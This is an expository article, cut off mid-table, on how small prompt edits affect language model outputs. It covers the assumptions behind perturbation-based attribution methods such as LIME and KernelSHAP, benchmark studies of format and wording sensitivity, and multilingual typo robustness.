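# Small prompt edits, large output changes, and the reliability of perturbation-based explanations of language models

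## How regression on edited prompts explains a model, and what it assumes

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by experiment. An analyst edits the input many times, records how the output changes, and uses those records to score each part of the input. The edits are called perturbations, and the set of scores is called the attribution. The analyst only needs to be able to run the model, not see its internals. Researchers developed these methods largely for classifiers, which sort texts or images into categories, and later applied them to large language models, where the input is a prompt and the parts are usually its words. The scores often come from a linear regression on the edited prompts and their outputs.

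This kind of regression suits a model whose output changes only slightly when the prompt changes slightly, and whose responses to separate edits add up. Language models can violate both assumptions. Changing one word or comma, or introducing a typo, sometimes alters an entire answer. Discussions of the problem tend to use "instability" for several things: a model's output changing because of the edit, a model choosing its words partly at random and so giving different answers to the same prompt, an explanation method choosing its edits at random, and the effects of edits not adding up. These problems need different remedies, and not all of them are faults of the model.

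### Scoring words by removing them

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which can be split into two tokens, roughly "sp" and "ending". From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. This log-probability is the quantity to explain. We keep the answer fixed, edit the prompt and measure how the log-probability changes.

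The simplest way to score a word is to remove it and see how the output changes. If $f(X)$ is the output for the full prompt, the score of word $i$ is $f(X)$ minus the output for the prompt without word $i$. Miglani and colleagues note that because each word is removed on its own, the scores can miss the joint effects of words. Removing words in many random combinations captures those effects in the data, but the regression still reduces them to one number per word.

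### LIME on a text

The best-known method of this type is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced for classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Mardaoui and Garreau later worked out what the released software does when it explains a text of $d$ distinct words, in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020).

1. Draw masks. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each word that stays and a 0 for each word that goes. LIME picks a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, all equally likely, then picks $s$ words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. The default is 5,000 samples, the first of which is the untouched text.
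2. Query the model. Each edited text goes through the model, and LIME records the output $y_i$, for instance the probability of one category.
3. Weight each sample by its similarity to the original. LIME takes the cosine distance between the mask and a list of all ones, which comes to $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$, and turns it into a weight:
$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$
The number $\nu$ is the kernel width. A larger $\nu$ lets heavily edited texts count for more.
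4. Fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one on these samples. It has the form $g(z)=\beta_0+\beta_1 z_1+\dots+\beta_d z_d$, and LIME chooses the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors smallest. The software adds a mild penalty on large coefficients, which Mardaoui and Garreau treat as negligible for a few dozen words and 5,000 samples.
5. Read off the coefficients. $\beta_j$ is the score of word $j$.

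According to the LIME documentation, the software also returns R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² is a common measure of fidelity.

The procedure works as intended on simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, given enough samples, a model that only detects one word produces a coefficient of 1 for that word and 0 for all others, and that in small decision trees the deciding words get the large coefficients. In the LIME repository's tutorial, a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts gave one post a 0.57 probability of being atheist. LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words brought the probability close to 0.31, the value obtained by subtracting their scores from 0.57. Both words come from the message header, so the explanation also showed that the classifier had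 a bad reason for its correct prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the samples and showing the user the result.

The method carries over to language models with few changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find which parts of a supplied document led a model to its answer. It mostly removes sentences instead of words, draws every possible mask with equal probability, and drops the similarity weights. It predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of the answer's probability $p$, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 and a linear model's predictions do not. It fits the regression with LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a document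 of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both had close to the sum of their separate effects. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same settings for its surrogates.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, a year after LIME. It keeps LIME's masks and linear surrogate but changes the weights. Its target is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. In a prompt, a word's Shapley value is the change in output from adding that word, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear regression returns exactly these values if a mask that keeps $k$ of $M$ words has the weight
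$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$
The formula gives infinite weight to the empty text and to the full text, so the surrogate must match the model on both, and the scores must sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the two. (*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these two requirements as constraints on the regression.) Among the other masks, those that keep almost all or almost none of the words get the most weight: with ten words, a mask missing one word weighs 0.1 and a mask missing five weighs 0.0014. LIME's weights only fall as more words are removed. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that switching between the two weightings significantly changes how a non-linear effect is divided among the features.

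### Additivity, and the case of "not bad"

All these surrogates assume additivity, meaning that the effect of removing several words is the sum of their separate effects. Negation easily breaks this assumption. Suppose a model scores the sentiment of a review, with positive numbers for praise. The score is 0 when "not" and "bad" are both absent, -0.2 with "not" alone, -0.8 with "bad" alone, and +0.4 with "not bad". Fitting a linear surrogate to these four cases with equal weights gives an intercept of -0.35, a coefficient of +0.5 for "not" and a coefficient of -0.1 for "bad".

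| Words kept | Model's score | Equal-weight surrogate | KernelSHAP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | -0.35 | 0 |
| "not" | -0.2 | +0.15 | +0.5 |
| "bad" | -0.8 | -0.45 | -0.1 |
| "not bad" | +0.4 | +0.05 | +0.4 |

The surrogate is off by 0.35 in every row. Its squared errors sum to 0.49 against a total variation of 0.75, so R² is about 0.35. The coefficients average opposite effects. "Bad" lowers the score by 0.8 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.6 when "not" is present, so its coefficient is -0.1. A reader who sees that coefficient would conclude that "bad" hardly matters.

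KernelSHAP produces the same two coefficients here, with an intercept of 0. It must match the scores for the full phrase and the empty text exactly, which leaves an error of 0.7 on each single word. Across all four cases, it fits worse than predicting the average score every time. Removing one word at a time from "not bad" gives different values, +1.2 for "not" and +0.6 for "bad". All these calculations are correct, but the results differ because "bad" has no single effect in this model and each method averages its effects differently.

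An R² of 0.35 would alert a careful user to the poor fit, but in a longer text R² can be high despite the same problem. If we add ten words to the example, each of which shifts the score by 0.5 up or down regardless of the others, and fit all the masks with equal weights, R² rises to about 0.85. The added words now account for most of the variation, while the coefficient of "bad" is still -0.1.

### Disproportionate change and local smoothness

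Additivity describes how effects combine, which is separate from how large they are. The natural measure of whether a change is disproportionate is the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between the prompts that produced them:
$$\frac{D_{\text{out}}(f(x),f(x'))}{D_{\text{in}}(x,x')}$$
This ratio has no absolute scale, so a change is disproportionate when its ratio is large compared with those of other edits, using the same two distance measures. The researcher chooses both measures.

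LIME measures the size of an edit by cosine distance, which depends only on how many words are missing. Deleting "not" from a text of thirty distinct words gives a distance of 0.017, and so does deleting "the". *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) presents a relative of LIME for generated text that uses Word Mover's Distance instead. This measure places words in a space where words of similar meaning lie close together, then finds the least total movement that turns one text into the other. Replacing "film" with "movie" should therefore be a small edit, and replacing "film" with "invoice" a large one. Counting changed letters, by contrast, would put "bad" and "bed" closer together than "film" and "movie".

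The numerator raises the same issue. Under exact comparison, the answers "Paris" and "It is Paris" are as different as "Paris" and "Rome", while a distance based on meaning puts the first pair almost together. If answers are compared exactly but prompts are compared by meaning, nearly every paraphrase will produce a very large ratio, because the prompt has barely changed and any rewording of the answer counts as a complete change. If prompts are compared exactly but answers are compared by meaning, the ratio can miss a change from "yes" to "no" inside two otherwise similar paragraphs.

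Local smoothness is the assumption that the ratio never exceeds some bound $L$ for prompts near the one under study. This is the Lipschitz condition:
$$D_{\text{out}}(f(x),f(x')) \le L \cdot D_{\text{in}}(x,x')$$
The smallest $L$ that works is the largest ratio in the neighbourhood. The gSMILE paper states a version for its own measure of change, the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the model's output distributions for a prompt $x$ and an edited prompt $\hat{x}$. Any two such pairs $a$ and $b$ should satisfy
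$$|W_a-W_b| \le L\,(\lVert x_a-x_b\rVert+\lVert\hat{x}_a-\hat{x}_b\rVert)$$
If both pairs start from the same prompt and one leaves it unedited, this means the output shifts by at most $L$ times the size of the edit.

Smoothness in this sense neither implies nor follows from additivity, which the linear surrogate assumes. If the four "not bad" scores are divided by 100, no single word changes the output by more than 0.012, but R² is still 0.35. Conversely, a linear surrogate perfectly reproduces a model that scores 1,000 when the prompt contains "please" and 0 when it does not, even though that one word changes the output by 1,000. For any proposed $L$, some additive model exceeds it. The amount a language model's output changes after small edits therefore does not, by itself, show whether its linear explanations are right.

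The gSMILE paper justifies the linear surrogate with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its value and slope there. It bases this on "the differentiability of Lipschitz functions", and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) repeats the step in the same words. But a Lipschitz function can have corners, where it is not differentiable. For example, $|x|$ satisfies the condition with $L=1$ and has no slope at zero. This matters because gSMILE fits a distance from the original output, which is zero at the original prompt and cannot be negative. At such a minimum, the slope either does not exist, so there is no Taylor expansion, or is zero, so the expansion predicts that no word has any effect. A linear surrogate may still fit the sampled edits, but a Taylor expansion around the original prompt does not explain why.

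A prompt also has no slope in the strict sense, because a slope is the limit of a ratio of changes as the edit shrinks to zero, and even the smallest edit to text changes one character and with it at least one token. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is therefore better understood as an average of finite jumps. Which jumps enter the average depends on which masks the explainer draws and how it weights them. The Lipschitz condition is also uninformative here unless $L$ is specified. A prompt of $d$ words has only $2^d$ masks, and among finitely many pairs of masks some ratio is the largest, so every model with finite scores satisfies the condition on its masks for some $L$.

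### How local is "local"?

LIME's text samples tend to be far from the original text. For a text with $d$ distinct words, LIME chooses how many to delete uniformly between 1 and $d$, so it deletes $(d+1)/2$ on average, slightly more than half. With thirty distinct words, the average is 15.5, and only about 167 of the 4,999 random samples lack exactly one word, or five or six samples for each word.

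The similarity weights are meant to correct for this but do so only partly. With the default width, $\nu=0.25$, a text with half its words deleted has a cosine distance of $1-\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.293$ and a weight of $\exp(-0.686)\approx 0.50$. The code in the LIME repository multiplies the distance by 100 and sets the width to 25, which gives the same weights. A text missing a quarter of its words has a weight of 0.87, and one missing three quarters still has a weight of 0.14. When the original text is long, versions missing more than half their words carry about 18% of the total weight. The weighted average share of missing words is about 30%, which few people would call a slight variation on the original.

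ContextCite samples all masks with equal probability, so most remove about half the sentences. For a document with 98 sentences, nearly all masks remove between 39 and 59, and the regression gives no extra weight to samples closer to the full document. Interpreto, a newer explanation library, perturbs each word with probability 0.5 by default and draws 100 samples. Sampling this widely is reasonable for predicting what happens when large parts of the input are missing, but it is poorly suited to explaining how changing one word affects the output.

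The explanation can depend on the width. In one experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at $\nu\approx 0.1$ and a positive one above 0.2, and they knew of no principled way to choose the width. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list "which neighbourhood is local?" as one of five choices that determine what an attribution means, and they want studies to report the answer.

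The "not bad" example shows how such a reversal arises. The coefficient of "bad" is +0.6 when the neighbourhood is so narrow that only the full phrase and its two one-word deletions matter, and -0.1 when all four cases have equal weight. An exactly additive model would give the same coefficients at every width, because one linear formula would fit every mask without error. So if a sign flips as the neighbourhood grows, and the explainer has drawn enough samples to rule out chance, the effects of the words are not additive.

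## Changes of format and wording that keep the meaning

Prompt sensitivity is the amount a model's output changes when researchers edit a prompt without changing what it asks. Ideally the output would not change at all, so measuring prompt sensitivity is a simple way to check how strongly language models respond to small edits. The measured amount depends on the model, the type of edit, and how the researchers score the answers.

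### FormatSpread

The best-known early measurements come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). Their tool, FormatSpread, writes the same task in many equivalent formats. It treats a format as a series of fields, such as "Passage: [text]", each with a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. Equivalent formats must have the same structure and descriptor wording, but they can differ in the descriptors' capitalisation, the separators, the spacing between fields and the labels of list items, so "(A)" can become "[I]" or "1.". The instructions and solved examples stay the same, except that references to the list labels change to match.

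The spread is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst:
$$\text{spread}=\max_i \text{acc}(p_i)-\min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$
With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points across several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats per task and found a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Using a larger model or more solved examples did not remove the problem. No format was generally good, either. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

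Some of these differences came from a single change. In a task that sorts passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give 25%. But only 11% of single changes shifted accuracy by 5 points or more.

Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy changes gradually from one format to the next. They made two successive changes to a format and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did so in 32.4% of the sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, close to the 33.3% expected from three numbers in random order. Additive effects could produce a higher proportion. It would be half if the two changes concerned different features and each shifted accuracy by its own fixed amount, with up and down equally likely. The test is only suggestive, because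 each accuracy came from 250 questions, and where the true differences are small, sampling error alone pushes the proportion towards a third.

### Newer models and a wider range of edits

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on a wider range of edits. Its word-level edits include typing errors, extra spaces, split or merged words and the deletion of very common words. Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The edits also include paraphrases written by GPT-4o. In human and automated checks, 99.8% of the edited questions examined still contained everything needed to answer them.

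The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

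Rewriting a whole question usually mattered less than damaging a few of its words. This is a problem for any explainer that measures distance by meaning, because it should count both paraphrases and misspellings as small edits. Romanou and colleagues caution that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to read than the original, which would hide some of the sensitivity. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering only slightly reduced the average loss from three word-level edits, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

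Edits can also compound. On Qwen3-8B, some pairs of edits lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either edit alone. The result depended on the order of the edits, which a mask cannot represent.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended answers on a larger scale. Gemini-2.5-flash rewrote each of 12,000 instructions ten times, which gave 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher mean score across their eleven versions tended to have a lower standard deviation. The fitted line was
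$$\text{mean}=93.60-1.083\times\text{standard deviation}$$
with an R² of 0.70. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that good performance and robustness have shared causes in the wording of the prompt.

The correlation is strong, but much of it could arise without any such cause. Scores stop at 100, so an instruction with a high mean has little room for variation, and a single failure both lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. Ten answers scoring 95 and one scoring 20 have a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of about 22. Without the failure, the mean is 95 and the standard deviation is 0. Not all the rewrites kept the meaning, either. Some made the instruction deliberately vague or surrounded it with irrelevant text, but the judge still compared every answer with the original instruction. Qwen-plus also answered each prompt only once, so the variation includes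 any randomness in its answers to an unchanged prompt.

Xie and colleagues then had a program add technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. For coding tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the mean rose from 77.2 to 83.2. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. Greater stability does not always come with better answers. Part of the gain in stability comes from narrower requests. In their example, a request to sort a list becomes one that mentions QuickSort, which leaves the model fewer ways to answer.

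There is little evidence on how rewording affects alignment evaluations, which test models for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery. A small test in mid-2026 covered fourteen models and 26 types of rewording, and repeated the unchanged prompts 20 times as a control. In the flattery evaluation, rewording changed almost all models' scores more than repetition did. The results for honesty and attempted persuasion were less clear, and no type of rewording had a consistent effect across all three evaluations. The scores of more capable models did not generally vary less. The test shows that wording can affect the results of such evaluations, but it used only seven original prompts, which is too few to establish how often this happens.

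### Benchmark accuracy and the answer to one question

Most of these figures describe accuracy over a whole benchmark, whereas an attribution explains one output for one prompt. Accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two templates and gets 70 right each time, so the spread is zero. If it gets 15 questions right only under the first template and another 15 only under the second, the choice of template still determines whether it is right on 30 questions.

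The spread in benchmark scores across templates can understate the average spread per question, but never overstate it. Let $s_{jl}$ be the score on question $j$ under template $l$, with $m$ questions. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) notes that
$$\max_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl}-\min_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl}\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\left(\max_l s_{jl}-\min_l s_{jl}\right)$$
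where the left side is the benchmark spread and the right side is the average spread per question. The inequality holds because a single template can't score higher than the best template chosen separately for each question, or lower than the worst. The two sides are equal only if one template is best, and another worst, on every question.

Sadrieh measured the gap on eleven datasets with four fine-tuned models. On average, the difference in benchmark score between the best and worst templates left out 54% of the per-question spread. The figure was 41% for the larger Qwen model and 66% for the smaller one. The exception was HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, where a few templates did consistently badly and the benchmark spread therefore captured most of the variation.

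Romanou and colleagues separate the same two quantities with variances. If $p_j$ is the proportion of prompt versions under which the model answers question $j$ correctly, the total variance in correctness is
$$\operatorname{Var}(p_j)+\operatorname{mean}\big(p_j(1-p_j)\big)$$
The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second is zero for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and largest for one that it gets right half the time. It made up more than 25% of the variance for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the second term also includes any variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, and these shares are upper limits on the effect of the prompt version.

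Attribution depends on how edits change individual answers, but checking whether each answer is correct is too coarse a way to measure those changes. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.51 and answer B 0.49. An edit that swaps these probabilities changes the chosen answer but lowers the log-probability of A by only 0.04. An edit that lowers the probability of A from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the choice unchanged but lowers the log-probability by 0.50, over twelve times as much. Whether the answer changes is therefore weak evidence of whether the quantity being explained has jumped.

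### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that prompt sensitivity comes largely from how researchers mark answers. One common method compares the probabilities of the listed options and takes the highest, without letting the model write an answer. Another looks for fixed wording, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. With either method, a harmless change in the form of an answer can look like a loss of ability.

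Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. When answers were scored by comparing option probabilities, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when the judge was used. On a mathematics benchmark whose marking program already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was about 0.96 with either the program or the judge.

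FormatSpread reports similar results. When Sclar and colleagues required the output to begin with the correct answer, instead of ranking the options by probability, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. When accuracy was low, the model had often not given any of the valid options. Which format is better can also depend on the scoring method. In the stereotype task, the version without colons scored 78 points higher under probability ranking, but the version with colons scored 28 points higher when the output had to begin with the answer.

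The objection therefore holds for many of the large benchmark spreads. It applies less clearly to edits that damage words, because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format but left the question intact. Paraphrases also did little harm to most models in *Brittlebench*, though GPT-5 was an exception. The losses from word-level edits there need another explanation.

Individual answers are still unstable with better marking. Human annotators graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Even Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation was half a point, changed between right and wrong on 14% of the sampled questions. Hua and colleagues took the high agreement to mean that templates have minimal impact,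 which is fair for benchmark accuracy, but the remaining 27% matter more for attribution. They always used the model's most probable next token, so deliberate random sampling does not explain the changes in verdict.

A judge that recognises equivalent answers does not solve the problem for an explainer that tracks the log-probability of one fixed answer. If a new template leads the model to write "(1)" instead of "A", a benchmark that marks the answer wrong is making an error, but the log-probability of "A" actually falls, and the explainer's regression has to fit that change.

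### People also respond to wording

People's answers also depend on a question's wording, so a change in a model's output is not necessarily a defect. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same variations of instructions to five open models and to paid annotators, who rated how offensive texts were or named the emotion in them. Ten annotators answered each combination of text and instructions, and each annotator saw only one version of the instructions per task. The models gave 100 sampled answers per combination.

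Li and colleagues compared the answers under each variation with those under the original instructions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This does not show that people are more sensitive to wording, because two sets of ten answers will differ considerably by chance even under identical instructions. The variation in divergence between instructions is more informative. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the models' answers depended much more on the particular change in wording.

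People and models both responded most strongly when the available labels changed, for example when a seven-point scale replaced five verbal categories. This is reasonable, because changing the scale somewhat changes the question. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models. Still, reversing the labels produced a statistically significant shift in people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling them produced one in people's answers about emotions. The tasks were subjective, so a shift in the answers does not mean that either group made more mistakes.

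### When the output should change and does not

Low sensitivity can also be a fault. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises, and edited each one in up to ten cumulative steps. In one series they deleted more and more of the description, and in another they swapped words that determine the task, such as "max" for "min". They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem, so a program passed if it solved that problem, even when the edited prompt asked for something else.

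Deleting text had almost no effect. The three models in this series still passed about 85% of the time, close to their rate on the full problems, after what Ismailov and Asanova describe as the removal of 90% of the prompt. They may have removed less, because the method they describe removes 10% of the *remaining* tokens at each step, which leaves about 35% after ten steps. In either case, the models inferred much of the missing content from what was left.

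Swapping the decisive words should have made the original solution fail. Across six models, only 54% of the programs failed the original tests, which Ismailov and Asanova count as adapting to the change. Even this figure overstates how often the models adapted. Some of the failures were probably ordinary mistakes, since the models failed 8% to 15% of the unedited problems, and the later prompts contained several swaps instead of one. Versions of the models that reason before answering were no better at noticing the change.

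The main reason seems to be the name of the function the model had to complete, which often describes the task. Replacing it with the neutral name "solved" lowered the pass rate from 85% to 65% in the deletion series and from 46% to 34% in the swap series. With the name hidden, the first deletions still had little effect, and performance collapsed only after more than 80% of the words had been deleted. The name and the description can partly replace each other, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Deleting one word at a time would give low scores to the name and to most of the description, even though the model needs at least one of them.

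A low score for "max" in such a prompt could be correct. If the model recalls a familiar solution from the function name and ignores "max", the word did not contribute to the output, however important it is to the task. The measured effect also depends on which output is scored. In a third series, which replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones, the models' written reasoning often changed considerably while the program still passed the original tests. In those cases, an explainer would measure a large effect if it scored the reasoning, but none if it scored the program's behaviour.

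## Typing errors in many languages, and whether English is more sensitive

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* lists as a limitation of its method that token-level edits can cause disproportionately large changes in a model's output, "particularly in English". The paper's experiments used only English prompts, so they offer no comparison with other languages. Studies of typing errors come closest to testing the claim, because a wrong letter is a small edit possible in any alphabet. These studies have conflicting results for English, partly because they measure different things, and overall they give the claim little support.

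### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually built from a large collection of text, and common words tend to get their own token. The model receives a number for each token and looks up the vector stored for that number. If "doctor" is a single token, the model does not receive its letters. If a misspelling isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer represents it with other tokens, which have different vectors.

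Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, give the splits that several real tokenizers produce when someone swaps the last two letters of "doctor":

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

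Swapping two letters in a word can make GPT-4o's tokenizer replace one familiar token with two unrelated ones. ByT5 reads single bytes, so only the two swapped letters change in its input.

The effect of typing errors depends on the language because tokenizers cut some languages into smaller pieces than others. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits about 20% of English words and 71% of Turkish ones. Turkish uses suffixes for much of what English expresses with separate words, so many of its word forms are too rare to get their own token. An error can improve the split. The Gemma-2 tokenizer cuts the correct Turkish word "saatteki" into sa + atte + ki, which breaks up the root "saat" (hour). It cuts the misspelling "saatdeki" into saat + de + ki, which is the root and two suffixes. The writing system also matters. People usually type Chinese by spelling out the sound of a word in Latin letters and picking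 a character, so a slip may produce a different character instead of a misspelled word.

None of this predicts whether English should be more or less sensitive. English words are often single tokens, so an error that splits one into several tokens can disrupt the input more. But most models have been trained on far more English than any other language, including many English misspellings.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and tested them on 40 simple questions in five languages. Errors involving neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by an average of 18% of its original value in English and Italian, 19% in Chinese, 24% in Turkish and 26% in Farsi. Edits that changed word forms lowered accuracy more in English than in the other languages (24% against 4%), but the edits differed by language, with contractions and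 compounds among the English ones and derivations among the Turkish ones. Splitting misspelled words into different tokens is unlikely to fully explain the losses, because typing errors and similar noise lowered English accuracy by 14% in the ByT5 model, which has no word tokens to break up, and by an average of 15% across all fourteen models. This comparison is imperfect because the ByT5 model was trained on less text.

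Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, separated the effect of a misspelling from the effect of splitting a word into several tokens. In one of their examples, "young" becomes "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into you + neg. As a control, they gave the model the correctly spelled word split into two tokens, y + oung, which helped them find the parts of a model that respond specifically to misspellings. They also asked models to guess English words from their definitions, using only definitions that each model had already solved. Misspelling one key word lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% for the smallest Gemma 2 model and to 95% for the largest. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) also reports that larger models are less sensitive to such errors but still affected.

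### Keyboard errors in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. Its program, MulTypo, imitates typing slips on each language's keyboard layout. It replaces a letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard, inserts an extra letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. It puts more errors in longer words, never picks a word's first letter, and leaves numbers intact so that mathematics problems keep their quantities. At least 15 people per language judged sample sentences, and in every language except Arabic they rated MulTypo's errors as significantly more natural than random ones.

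Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on text with typing errors in 10%, 40% and 70% of words. Performance fell most on tasks that required reasoning. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, the Qwen models' accuracy fell from around 40% to around 27% at the highest error rate. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, their scores barely changed at the 10% rate.

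The next table gives the drop in score at the 10% error rate as a percentage of the score on clean text, averaged over all tasks. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | -2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | -0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
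| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is among the most robust languages in all three families. This is true for Gemma and OLMo, but with Qwen four of the other seven languages lost less. Small differences in this table mean little. Typing errors are unlikely to have made the Gemma models better at English, so the 2% gain suggests how much these averages vary by chance. The averages also cover somewhat different tasks, because not every dataset exists in every language.

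The ranking also changes if the loss is measured in points instead of percentages. The Qwen models lost 3.5 points in English, more than in any other language except Hindi and Bengali. The OLMo models lost 1.7 points in English and 1.2 in Bengali, but their clean Bengali score was only 20.3, so as a percentage the Bengali loss was twice the English one. Both measures are valid, but when a model is already weak in a language, its loss looks large as a percentage and small in points because it had few correct answers to lose.

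In two further tests, English was less sensitive to errors than some other languages. When three Qwen models attempted 60 harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition in five languages, heavy errors generally did more damage in Russian and Bengali than in English, German or French. When Gemma models translated text, errors did less harm in English source texts than in texts being translated into English, although this comparison changes both the input and output languages.

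The kind of error matters as much as the language. In a comparison across four languages, one Gemma model scored 38.8% on MGSM with MulTypo's errors at the 70% rate, but 12.0% with random errors at the same rate. Part of that difference may arise because MulTypo leaves numbers intact. Still, two studies could both report accuracy under "70% typos" and get results that differ threefold because they generated the typos differently.

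### Real misspellings from Wikipedia

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about English. They built a dictionary of real misspellings in six languages from single-character corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. They then trained nine models, with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, on clean examples of three tasks and tested them on clean and misspelled text.

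On XNLI, English had the largest loss in eight of the nine models and tied with German in the other. The excess was greatest in small models. The five sizes of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, give the clearest comparison because they share a design:

| mT5 model | Points lost in English | Average points lost in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 8.1 | 3.8 |
| 580 million | 10.2 | 5.0 |
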